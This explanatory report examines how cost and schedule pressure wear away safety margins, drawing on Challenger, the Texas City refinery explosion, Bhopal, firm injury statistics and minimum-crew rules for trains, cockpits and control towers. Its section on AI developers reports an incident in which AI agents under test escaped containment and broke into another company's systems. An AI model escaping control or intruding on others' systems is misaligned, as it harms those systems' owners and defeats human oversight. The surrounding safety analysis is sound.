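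The budget affected which problems got attention. NASA always stopped flying to repair an obvious threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but according to Vaughan, it lacked the time and resources to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Before Challenger, the agency had also reduced its safety workforce while increasing the number of flights. The safety office depended on NASA for funding and could not run its own tests, so it could do little to challenge the engineers' assessments.

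David Woods, who studies how people manage complex systems, describes the daily choices behind such drift. His *How to design a safety organization* (2012) distinguishes acute goals, such as meeting today's schedule, from chronic goals, such as safety. When pressure rises, hardworking people "sacrifice" the chronic tasks because those can wait. Woods observes that, paradoxically, investment in safety matters most when an organization can least afford it.

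These sacrifices can be very small. *Success and sacrificing decisions in the field*, published by the wildland firefighting association IAWF, describes a work crew whose traffic control is two hours and 15 minutes late. The crew is due at another site, and its members ask their boss whether they can just run across the road and pull off some tape. It is daylight and the nearest cars are still 100 yards away, and the boss agrees. If nobody is hurt, the next crew short of time has a precedent for doing the same.

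Senior managers make similar choices. Before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in their Singapore office's dealings. Reason quotes the bank's treasurer, who later admitted that balancing the books should have come first, but "there was always something else more pressing".

The word "deviance" can mislead, however. *Making room for slack* argues that adaptation is not deviance and that every system needs it to work safely. Rasmussen observed that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can stage a strike by following them exactly. Counting broken rules is therefore a poor way to measure drift. A departure from procedure is dangerous if it uses up margin that nobody then restores, and a budget cut can do the same without breaking any rule.

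### Spare capacity attracts other work

Slack can also disappear without a budget cut, because other work absorbs it. Sailors in Britain's Royal Navy had less to do as steam replaced sail in the second half of the 19th century. According to Reason, officers put them to work polishing, and a gleaming ship became the main way to get promoted. Crews took the heavy watertight doors off their hinges and polished them so much that they were no longer watertight. The navy still had the sailors, but it used their spare time for work that made its ships less safe.

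New technology often fails to create lasting slack. Cook and Rasmussen cite the "law of stretched systems", which holds that every system operates at its capacity because people use any improvement to do more. A hospital that buys a faster scanner can keep the saved hours free for emergencies or schedule more patients, but only scheduling more patients brings in revenue.

Staff who expect to lose their spare capacity may hide it. Cook and Rasmussen describe nurses and doctors in full hospitals who claimed that an empty bed was still being cleaned, or kept a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for someone else. This protects one ward but worsens the shortage in the others, and it misleads managers about how much slack the hospital has.

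Woods compares safety to a shared fishery, where each boat gains by catching a little more but the whole fleet suffers when the fish run out. Similarly, a manager who borrows a maintenance crew for a week gets all the benefit, while the added risk falls on the entire plant. But Woods also cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people who share such resources often preserve them through trust, shared norms and overlapping authorities.

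### When it pays to keep the margin

Managers do pay for safety, and some do so for decades. If they always put production first, hazardous industries would have far more accidents than they do. Reason cites a 1983 study by Kjellén that compared safe and unsafe companies, matched on other variables, and found that top managers' concern with safety best distinguished them. The direction of cause is uncertain, since managers may find it easier to show concern at a company that is already running well, but the differences between companies are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety margins inevitably erode.

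Incentives favor safety when an unsafe plant also produces less. A nuclear plant earns nothing while its reactor is shut down, so preventing breakdowns protects revenue. This helps explain why the plant that *On the Edge* calls Medallion Juncture could afford generous maintenance in its good years. Frequent, visible harm has a similar effect because it gives managers and workers quick feedback. Reason notes that miners and construction workers stay wary even under poor management because the dangers are in front of them. Regulators can strengthen the incentive by making near misses costly. An accident also strengthens it for a while. Woods observes that safety staff feel bolder about halting production after a failure, but that the memory fades and the old pressures return.

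The high cost of accidents protects safety margins less than it seems to, because the company may not bear all of it. In the earlier example, a company with only $80 million to lose could go bankrupt after a $200 million accident and leave others to bear the rest. The extra risk therefore costs the company at most $800,000 a year on average, so a cut that saves $1 million looks profitable. The cut also looks profitable to a manager who expects to leave before an accident happens.

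Some cuts are improvements. If an accident would cost $50 million in total, the cut in the example would add only $500,000 a year in average losses while saving $1 million a year. Other cuts remove waste without adding risk. Rasmussen argued that working close to a boundary people can see may be safer than demanding a large margin that will erode unpredictably under pressure. He also warned that people may use up extra margin by working faster or taking more chances, as some drivers do when they get better brakes. But good cuts and dangerous ones are both usually followed by years without an accident, so managers can't use those years to tell which kind they have made.

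The case histories are also weak evidence of how often cost pressure does harm. Investigators write long reports about organizations that drifted into disaster, but rarely about those that drifted just as far and recovered, or cut their budgets and were fine. Statistics on company finances and injuries are a better test.

### Drift at AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this research to frontier AI developers, the companies training AI models that are among the most capable yet built. They draw four mechanisms of drift from Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, and argue that all four are already operating in AI.

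The first is production pressure. Companies are racing one another, and the United States is competing with China, so a safety test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues say that people who urge caution now have to prove that a release is dangerous, as the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to. The second is false assurance. When a model passes its tests and causes no catastrophe, people take this as proof that the model and the tests are sound, which is the mistake in the five-year example.

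The other two concern who knows about a problem and who can act on it. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate parts of a company, so a warning may never reach the people deciding on a release. Outside oversight is weak because developers largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues compare this arrangement to Boeing's, in which company employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 Max on the regulator's behalf. They conclude that a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift toward failure.

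Kroll and colleagues reach a similar view, though they reject the focus on hypothetical AI catastrophes. They see constant rushed work and short-term financial thinking across the technology industry, and note that organizations often treat safety work as an added cost and a source of delay.

Barkett and colleagues argue mainly by analogy. They do not measure how much staff, compute or testing time any developer has cut. They point to safety researchers who resigned in public and to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. The incident is serious evidence that containment failed, but inexperience or a very hard technical problem could have caused it as easily as gradually falling standards. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and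 they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the central gap in their argument, writing that "consistency is not proof". Revisions to a company's safety policy could reflect drift or learning. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did before their accidents, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures remain.

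The proposed test is to track how safety policies change over time. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if standards are drifting. Researchers could start now, because many policies and their earlier versions are public. The two explanations will sometimes be hard to separate, since a rival's new model can bring both competitive pressure and new information about what such models can do. Published policies also leave out much of what matters for slack, such as whether a team got the three extra weeks of testing it asked for.

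## Cost cuts before industrial disasters

Companies rarely publish their internal arguments over budgets and staffing, but a disaster can make them public. After a 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, federal investigators read more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. Their report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes the accident and the years of cost cutting that preceded it. The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, also followed cost cuts and killed far more people, but its record is less complete.

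### The explosion at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers were restarting a unit that makes high-octane gasoline ingredients. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood 158 feet high, but the control-room display showed about 8 feet and falling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the glass gauge on the tower was too dirty to read.

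The liquid overflowed into a pipe, forced open three relief valves and poured into a drum with a tall stack open to the air. It shot out of the top and evaporated, and the vapor exploded at 1:20 p.m., probably when an idling pickup truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

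The missing safeguard was a flare, a burner that destroys flammable vapor before it can form a cloud. The refinery had used a drum and stack on this unit since the 1950s and had never connected them to a flare, even when it replaced both in 1997. Amoco, which owned the refinery until its merger with BP, had an internal standard that called for phasing out such stacks. In the 15 years before the explosion, staff proposed removing the stacks several times, and managers refused each time, mainly because of cost.

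One of those proposals, made in 1993, would have cost $400 million. A cheaper opportunity came in 2002, when engineers designing a flare line for a neighboring unit asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve this unit too. A smaller pipe would save $150,000. The refinery's manager, who was under financial pressure and unsure what future regulations would require, chose the smaller pipe and wrote that the project should "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".

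A flare would have made the explosion less likely but not impossible. The drum was too small for so much liquid, and the investigators cite an accident elsewhere in which an overfilled tower sent liquid to a flare, which failed and caused a fire.

### What Amoco and BP cut

The cuts began under Amoco and continued after the 1999 merger.

| Period | Change at Texas City |
|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | Maintenance spending fell 41% |
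| 1992–2000 | Capital spending fell 84% |
| 1998–1999 | Fixed costs fell 23%, and capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell 45% |
| 1998–2004 | The training budget for BP's local sites, including the refinery, fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and training staff from 28 to 8 |
| 2005 | BP ordered another 25% cut in capital spending, and the refinery's leader won back less than half of it |

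In 1999 BP's chief executive told business units to cut costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels. The head of one BP refinery thought this was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut. The Texas City refinery came close to the target. It cut fire drills, safety committee meetings, training courses and inspection staff.

Low spending only partly explains the refinery's condition. Managers raised maintenance spending by a third in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An industry benchmark showed Texas City spending more on maintenance than comparable refineries, and in 2004 its leaders set a goal of closing that gap. The benchmark did not measure the backlog of repairs. A plant that has put off maintenance for ten years may need to spend more than comparable plants just to keep its condition from getting worse.

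The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, criticized how managers set refinery budgets. Before 2002, they had based each year's budget on the previous year's spending without working out what the refinery needed. The panel did not consider the absolute level of funding decisive, because the refineries with the most reliable equipment are often not the biggest spenders on maintenance.

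### One operator for three units

In 1999 BP merged the control-room jobs for two of the refinery's units, and it later added a third, leaving one operator to run all three. BP itself estimated that this took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal operation, or 88 percent of the operator's time. A startup requires much more manual control and judgment than normal operation, and the operator had an hour and a half of slack for one on the morning of the explosion.

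BP was repeatedly warned that one control-room operator was too few for startups. Its reviews of the new arrangements in 1999 and 2001 both recommended a second, but the refinery brought one in only for certain steps. A supervisor raised the problem again about five months before the explosion. The thinking behind lean crews predated the merger. A consultant's study for Amoco in 1994 had described crews with "no additional personnel on hand to guard against 'peaks'", and estimated that matching the leanest refineries would save $42 million to $61 million at two sites.

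The refinery employed other people who could have caught the error, but that day they were absent or assigned to other work. The only supervisor who knew the unit left in the morning for a family emergency, and nobody with the right experience took over. Two technicians who could have helped were working on another unit's startup. The most experienced operator on the shift was organizing contractors and training two newcomers.

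Those who remained were probably tired. The control-room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. Three colleagues had worked 31, 33 and 37 days in a row. The investigators estimated that the operator had lost about 43 hours of sleep over that period. They thought fatigue helped explain why the crew kept trying to relieve spikes in the tower's pressure without asking what was causing them. According to the Baker panel, BP's own investigators also listed fatigue as a root cause but could not tie any particular action to it.

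### Warnings, and the dispute over money

In 2002 a new director thought the refinery was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. It reported more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years and serious concern about a major accident. A follow-up study that year attributed the poor state of the equipment to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. BP's managers received both studies. Within weeks of the first, BP's head office in London was telling refineries to curb spending.

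In March 2004 a pipe ruptured and started a fire that caused $30 million in damage. The year before, an inspector had recommended examining that piping, but nobody did. In January 2005 consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported that workers considered production pressure, time pressure and understaffing the main causes of accidents at the site. The safety manager wrote in February, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening".

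The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost cutting and underinvestment had left the refinery vulnerable to catastrophe. BP disagreed, and its spokesperson said in EHS Today's *CSB* that the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as root causes. The Baker panel did not take a side, because BP had set it up to examine safety management at all five of its American refineries. A panel member told Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman* (2007) that the panel had been told not to assign blame or duplicate the federal investigation. The panel also never saw the refineries' detailed budget requests, so it could not tell whether BP had knowingly refused money for safety.

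The evidence that cost and time pressure contributed to the explosion is strongest for the missing flare and second operator. People had asked for both, managers had decided against them at least partly to save money, and each would have directly addressed what went wrong. The evidence is slightly weaker for the broken instruments. Managers knew before the startup that the level transmitter, the gauge and a pressure valve were faulty, but the maintenance shutdown ended without repairs because of its schedule. The company-wide 25 percent target is linked to the explosion through all of these, and that link is hard to measure. Some causes had little to do with money. The night shift left the day shift a vague logbook entry, BP put trailers in a dangerous place, and in most startups over the previous five years crews had filled the tower beyond the range of its instrument.

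### Bhopal

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made pesticide in Bhopal from methyl isocyanate, or MIC, a very toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of December 2, 1984, a runaway reaction in a storage tank released a cloud of MIC over the city. Several thousand people are known to have died.

The Bhopal plant was losing money. According to an account in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, sales were far below forecast and the pesticide cost four times as much to make there as in the United States. The company had decided to close the plant and ship it out of India, and workers were using up the last batch of methyl isocyanate (MIC). Any spending on safety would have had little time to pay for itself, but the tanks were as dangerous as ever.

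Three systems should have protected the city, but none of them was working. A refrigeration unit was meant to keep the MIC cold so that any reaction would be slow, a scrubber to neutralize escaping gas with chemicals, and a flare to burn off what was left. *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, part of a series on a campaign website, quotes the company's own investigation, which found that staff had put the scrubber on standby on October 23, after MIC production ended, and had taken the flare out of service for maintenance. The refrigeration had been off since June, and *The Crime of Union Carbide 07* says the works manager shut it down to save money.

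Refrigeration had the greatest effect on the time available to respond. The tank stood at 15 to 20 degrees Celsius when it should have been near zero, and Union Carbide acknowledged in its investigation that a colder tank would have given people considerably longer to act. The plant's manual, quoted by Rediff (2010), specified an alarm at 11 degrees. Because the tank was always warmer than that, the alarm could no longer signal that a reaction had begun.

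Cuts had also left fewer people who might have noticed problems. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) draws on several earlier studies of the Bhopal disaster and lists reduced staffing, high turnover and poor maintenance among its root causes. CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010) cites a report that blamed cost-cutting for the loss of experienced staff and the use of untrained people in critical areas.

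There had been warnings here too. The National Academies' list includes a failure to act on safety concerns that inspectors had raised. In September 1984 Union Carbide received a safety survey of the West Virginia plant whose blueprints it had used for Bhopal. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, the survey described how leaking cooling water could set off a runaway reaction in an MIC storage tank. The works manager in Bhopal had called the claim that people living nearby were in danger "absolutely baseless".

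Cost cutting is a less complete explanation for Bhopal than for Texas City. The plant shut off the refrigeration and reduced its workforce to save money, but the scrubber was off because production had stopped, and the flare was off because it needed repair. Each decision may have looked reasonable to someone who assumed the other two systems would work, much as in Rasmussen's account of the Zeebrugge ferry. Much of the detail also comes from campaigners and journalists who strongly believe the company was guilty. Union Carbide has long maintained that a worker deliberately put water into the tank. Even if that is true, it explains only how the reaction started, and the state of the safeguards still affected how much time people had and how much gas escaped.

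### Looking backward from disasters

Investigators start with a disaster and look for what came before it, and almost any large company will have cut something. Suppose 60 percent of hazardous plants cut their budgets in a given decade. If cuts are harmless, 60 percent of disasters will follow cuts anyway. If cuts double the risk, the figure rises only to 75 percent. Two disasters would both follow cuts 36 percent of the time in the first case and 56 percent in the second, so such a pair is weak evidence that cuts cause harm. It is weaker still if a writer chose the pair because cuts had come first.

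Warnings pose the same problem. Eight days before the explosion, a Texas City business plan listed the risk that the refinery would kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Because 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, an average of one every 16 months, the stated risk was little more than the usual rate, though it looks prophetic in hindsight. The 2002 study deserves more weight because it cited specific evidence: the leaks and the overdue inspections. Even so, nobody knows how many refineries had equally alarming studies and never had an explosion.

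The Baker panel offers a rare partial check, because it examined four refineries that had not exploded as well as the one that had. The table gives average overtime for the three years before the explosion, and the share of operators in the panel's 2006 survey who disagreed that programs to prevent fires, explosions and leaks had enough money.

| Refinery | Operators' overtime, 2002–2004 | Maintenance overtime, 2002–2004 | Operators who thought funding inadequate |
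|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | 28% | 27% | 25% |
| Whiting, Indiana | 27% | 22% | 26% |
| Carson, California | 23% | 20% | 16% |
| Toledo, Ohio | 20% | 16% | 30% |
| Cherry Point, Washington | 16% | 13% | 24% |

Texas City was at or near the top on overtime, but Whiting's operators worked almost as much, and operators at Toledo were more worried about money. No one in 2004 could have singled out Texas City with confidence from these figures alone. The survey also took place after BP had begun spending heavily to repair the refinery, which may have improved its score. A fire at Toledo also killed workers in 2022, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), but that was too late to be good evidence of conditions there in 2005.

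Accident reports are more useful for showing how a cost cut causes harm than how often it does. An investigator can establish from a single accident that a refinery needed a second operator, that staff asked for one and that none was there. Estimating how much the missing operator raised the risk also requires knowing how many other refineries ran without a second operator and had no accident.

### Comparing firms

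Economists have compared many firms to see whether those under financial pressure have worse safety records. Nancy Rose's 1990 study followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that the less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. This agrees with the study of 74 nuclear plants in *On the Edge*, where low returns came before significant safety events. Both studies show a correlation, and bad management could easily cause both low profits and poor safety.

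Later studies deal with this problem better, but they measure ordinary workplace injuries, which are common enough to give economists plenty of data. The United States has more than 3.5 million workplace injuries and illnesses a year (Carrier Management, 2016). In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used the government's annual injury survey and found higher injury rates at firms with more debt. Rates also rose when a firm had a negative cash flow shock and fell when it had a windfall.

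An earlier version, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), explains why this is more than a correlation produced by bad management. It tracked individual workplaces and controlled for their permanent differences, so a sawmill that is always dangerous would not distort the result. It also used shocks that plausibly had nothing to do with how well managers ran the firm. These shocks had a larger effect at firms with a lot of debt, as one would expect if firms cut safety because they could not borrow to pay for it. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that firms short of cash tend to pay their lenders first, at the expense of spending whose value is harder to measure or takes longer to appear.

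The same research found that a firm's value falls substantially as injuries rise. Safety cuts made under pressure may therefore cost shareholders money as well as hurt workers. However, a loss in value does not prove that any particular cut was a mistake.

Firms can make such cuts without being short of cash. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that injury rates were higher at firms that exactly met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. A firm that lands just above a target has often worked hard to reach it. At the firms that met or narrowly beat forecasts, workloads had risen and spending that managers could easily cut was unusually low.

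Lenders can apply similar pressure. Loan contracts usually contain conditions called covenants, such as a limit on debt, and if a firm breaks one, its lender gains more power over how the firm is run. Economists had mostly studied the benefits of this supervision. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that it also made workplaces less safe for ordinary employees, and attributed this to the pressure to cut costs.

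Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates fell significantly after private equity firms bought companies, even though such buyouts usually add debt. They argue that private owners can concentrate on running the business well because they do not have to please the stock market every quarter. If they are right, debt itself does less harm than an urgent need for cash or good quarterly results.

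In 2004 BP's Texas City refinery made a profit of more than $1 billion, the highest in its history and more than any other BP refinery. BP cut its budget anyway, because senior managers thought the refinery used too much capital for what it earned. The case does not fit the simplest version of this research, in which poor firms neglect safety. Profit gives an organization the means to maintain slack, but its owners can still spend the money elsewhere.

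The statistics show that financial pressure tends to make workplaces less safe across many firms, most of which never had a disaster. This partly answers the hindsight objection, because the firms weren't chosen for having had accidents. The cases show how the same pressure can remove a specific safeguard against catastrophe. Neither kind of evidence shows how much a budget cut of a given size raises the chance of a disaster.

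### Injury rates and rare catastrophes

Injury rates are an unreliable measure of catastrophic risk, but BP used them as one at Texas City. In July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. Three workers died there that year, but the official rate does not count deaths. Releases of dangerous material from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

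The injury rate improved because managers worked on it. It was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004. Safety made up 10 percent of the bonus, and cost categories made up 50 percent. Staff made 48,000 observations of how people worked in 2004 alone, but they rarely examined the condition of equipment or managers' decisions. Senior executives considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. The federal workplace safety agency made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

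Slips, falls and vehicle accidents mostly have different causes from explosions. Gloves, seat belts and handrails prevent injuries but do not reduce the danger from a corroded pipe or a missing flare. Injury figures also depend on people reporting injuries. The 2005 business plan warned that Texas City staff were leaving some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences, and workers at Bhopal covered up near misses, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology.

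The studies of firms and injuries are still relevant, because a rise in injuries after a cash shortage is evidence that the firm cut something that protected people, perhaps training or maintenance, and the same cut could weaken its defenses against a catastrophe. A low or falling injury rate doesn't show whether those defenses are sound. Counts of leaks and overdue safety work measure that risk more directly, and the Texas City refinery had both leaks and overdue work. The share of safety tasks it finished on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. Its process safety manager said the decline began in 2003, when BP stopped counting the figure toward bonuses.

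## Minimum crews in trains, cockpits and nuclear control rooms

No American regulation set the number of operators in a refinery control room, so BP's managers were free to leave one person in charge of three units at Texas City. Regulators of railroads, airlines and nuclear plants do impose minimum staffing rules, which set how many qualified people must be present, and a manager who wants fewer usually has to ask the regulator for permission.

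A minimum-crew rule makes a kind of slack compulsory. On a quiet stretch of a flight, one pilot and an autopilot can do nearly all the work, so much of the copilot's time is spare. But the law requires a copilot, so an airline can't cut the position to save money. It pays for a second pilot on every flight, including the great majority on which one would have been enough.

### Two people on a train

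Since June 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) has required most American trains to carry at least two crew members. Crews had shrunk from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The two are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

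Regulators became interested in crew size after July 2013, when a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The explosions and fires killed 47 people. The engineer had parked the train on a slope for the night with too few hand brakes, and it rolled away after firefighters shut down the locomotive that was keeping the air brakes charged. A second person might have set more hand brakes or questioned the decision to set so few, but Canada's Transportation Safety Board could not conclude that a larger crew would have prevented the accident.

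In 2016 the American regulator proposed a two-person rule. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, calling the connection between Lac-Mégantic and crew size "tangential at best" and saying that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. In 2021 another appeals court threw out that decision, partly because the agency had not addressed the safety concerns people had raised, and the agency started again.

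The agency's case for the 2024 rule rests mostly on what the second person can do. A conductor can walk back and set hand brakes, which a lone engineer cannot do without leaving the train unattended. Conductors also call out signals, remind engineers of speed limits and notice when engineers are getting drowsy. One former engineer told the agency about a young child on the track who did not react to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved the child away.

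The agency also cited a rise in the rate of accidents caused by human error, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. This is weak support for a crew-size rule. The largest railroads were running their main-line trains with at least two people, so one-person crews can't explain much of the increase. The agency also argued that it was a bad time to remove a crew member because trains had grown longer, to nearly three miles in some cases.

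### The railroads' case for one

Some large railroads want to move the conductor from the train to a truck, where one person could serve several trains in an area and work regular shifts. Union Pacific told the Federal Railroad Administration that conductors mainly prepare trains for departure and occasionally fix minor mechanical problems. The agency replied that conductors are responsible for the safe running of the train under Union Pacific's own rules. The company had also revoked the certification of about 252 conductors in 2021 and 2022 for breaking operating rules, which suggests that the job involves more than the company described.

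The railroads would rely on positive train control, a system that automatically stops a train to prevent certain collisions and derailments. The regulator listed eight safety functions of a conductor that the system does not perform. The system also sometimes goes out of service, and people can enter the wrong information. Inspectors had seen engineers go beyond the track they had permission to use because they were busy responding to the system's prompts.

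The industry's other main argument is that one-person crews are common abroad and have no worse a safety record. The Association of American Railroads, a trade group, submitted studies by the consultancy Oliver Wyman comparing European and American railroads. Oliver Wyman concluded that crew size was not the defining factor in safety, and attributed lower accident rates to investment in infrastructure and technology. The regulator found the studies informative but unpersuasive. An average European freight train has about 40 cars, far fewer than the longest American ones, and often shares its line with frequent passenger trains. Unions added that Canada, whose railroads are much more like American ones, does not support smaller crews.

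The European record shows that one-person trains can be safe on a well-equipped network. But if good track and signals explain that record, it is little help in predicting the effect of removing the conductor from a three-mile train in Nebraska. The closest American example is the Indiana Rail Road, which has used some one-person crews since 1997. It runs about 500 miles of track in two states, serves mainly local industries, and says the change took a lot of research.

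Collecting better data would take a long time. If one-person crews had 50 percent more human-error accidents than the 2022 rate, researchers would need records from roughly 25 million train miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A railroad running ten 100-mile trips a day would take nearly 70 years to cover that distance. Disasters on the scale of Lac-Mégantic are so much rarer that researchers would learn almost nothing about them from a trial.

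### Exceptions and the court ruling

The rule allows some one-person crews. Small and regional railroads that had used them for at least two years can continue, even with hazardous cargo, if they notify the regulator and adopt certain safety measures. They can also start new one-person operations without hazardous cargo. One of the measures is an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm when the engineer has not touched the controls for a while (about two minutes at speeds below 20 miles per hour) and stops the train if nobody responds. An alerter can therefore stop the train in a conductor's place, but it cannot detect a wrong signal as a conductor might.

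The largest railroads need approval to run trains with one person, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous cargo that way. They must submit a risk assessment and show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than with two. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the regulator normally decides within 120 days of the request. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to cut the crew, whereas at Texas City it was on those who wanted a second operator.

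Six railroads and two trade groups sued, but on August 11, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority accepted research on teamwork and firsthand accounts of close calls as adequate evidence. It thought that demanding statistical certainty would mean waiting for enough trains to crash, and it cited an earlier decision that an agency can act before the harm it wants to prevent has occurred.

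The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, objected that the agency had not identified any accident caused by having one person instead of two. The agency had described the rule's benefits only in words because it lacked the data to put a dollar value on them. Branch also thought the agency had not explained why evidence that was too weak in 2019 had become good enough by 2024. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* makes a similar complaint and says that one-person crews have been operating safely. The majority answered partly on the legal ground that courts defer to agencies on technical judgments. Its ruling therefore establishes only that the rule was reasonable and leaves open whether two people are safer than one.

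The judges also disagreed about the cost. The regulator estimated $6.6 million over ten years, nearly all of it for paperwork and compliance by railroads using one-person crews. It left out the wages of second crew members because the big railroads were already paying them. The railroads said that the savings they would forgo were the largest cost, and that the standard for approval was almost impossible to meet. The majority called this speculation. The more readily the regulator approves requests to run one-person crews, the less the rule costs and the fewer jobs on the train it protects. If it rarely approves them, the rule sets a firm minimum crew size and costs much more than $6.6 million.

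The judges split over the rule, but administrations of both parties have supported it. The Biden administration issued it, and the Trump administration defended it in court. The engineers' union, the BLET, gave the Trump administration full credit for defending it.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

US airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, however automated the aircraft, and regulators can require a larger crew if the workload is too high for two. For decades, many jets also carried a flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared. Fatal accidents became rarer in the following decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control were also improving, which could have hidden any small harm from removing the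 third crew member.

How often pilots are incapacitated in flight depends on what one counts. Using reports from 2010 to 2014, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that it happened to a pilot on a large airliner about once in every 34,000 flights. The most common cause was stomach illness, followed by lasers pointed at the cockpit. The other pilot usually took over with little effect on the flight.

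An earlier US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study of American airline pilots from 1993 to 1998 counted only medical events and found them on 47 flights, or about one such flight per 1.7 million flight hours. If flights last two hours on average, the Australian figure is about 25 times higher. In the American study, the events seriously affected safety on seven flights and led to two nonfatal accidents.

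Even the lower figure is a problem for flying with one pilot. The study's flights had at least two pilots, so a lone pilot would become ill or impaired roughly once in 3.4 million hours. Regulators expect any equipment failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A lone pilot would fail about 300 times as often. To meet that standard, an automatic system would have to land the plane safely in all but about one of every 300 cases where the pilot couldn't. Two pilots are extremely unlikely to fall ill independently on the same flight.

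A second pilot is no backup if the same problem incapacitates both pilots. On a Helios Airways flight in 2005, the cabin failed to pressurize after takeoff from Cyprus and both pilots passed out from lack of oxygen. The plane flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people aboard. The second pilot also has to be in the cockpit to take over. On a Lufthansa flight to Seville in February 2024, the copilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the plane flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with no pilot in control. The captain got back in after the copilot partly recovered and opened the door, and landed in Madrid.

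Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a smaller reduction, in which both pilots would be on board but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Airlines could then make some long flights with two pilots instead of three or four. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre reported in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could adequately show this to be as safe as current practice. The pilot flying alone might fall ill or doze off, would sometimes need to use the toilet, and would have no one to catch mistakes. The resting pilot might be slow and confused when woken in an emergency. The agency then examined whether better cockpit technology could deal with these problems.

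### Controllers and the Washington collision

Air traffic control towers have staffing targets but no comparable minimum. The FAA calculates how many controllers each facility needs, but a facility normally stays open with fewer. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that 20 of the 26 most critical facilities had less than 85 percent of their target staffing. A National Academies committee reported in 2025 that part of the problem was uneven distribution, with some facilities overstaffed and others understaffed.

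When air traffic controllers are missing, managers can slow the traffic or give each controller more of it. Slowing traffic preserves the safety margin but causes delays. In November 2025, when many controllers were absent and the rest were working without pay during a government shutdown, the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports. Giving each controller more traffic is less noticeable, because a supervisor can do it by having one person work two positions.

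On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. One controller was handling both the helicopters and the planes using the runways, two jobs that the tower could staff separately. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in January 2026 that the high workload of the combined positions had worsened the tower team's performance and was among the causes. Controllers gave the two crews inadequate information about each other and did not issue safety alerts.

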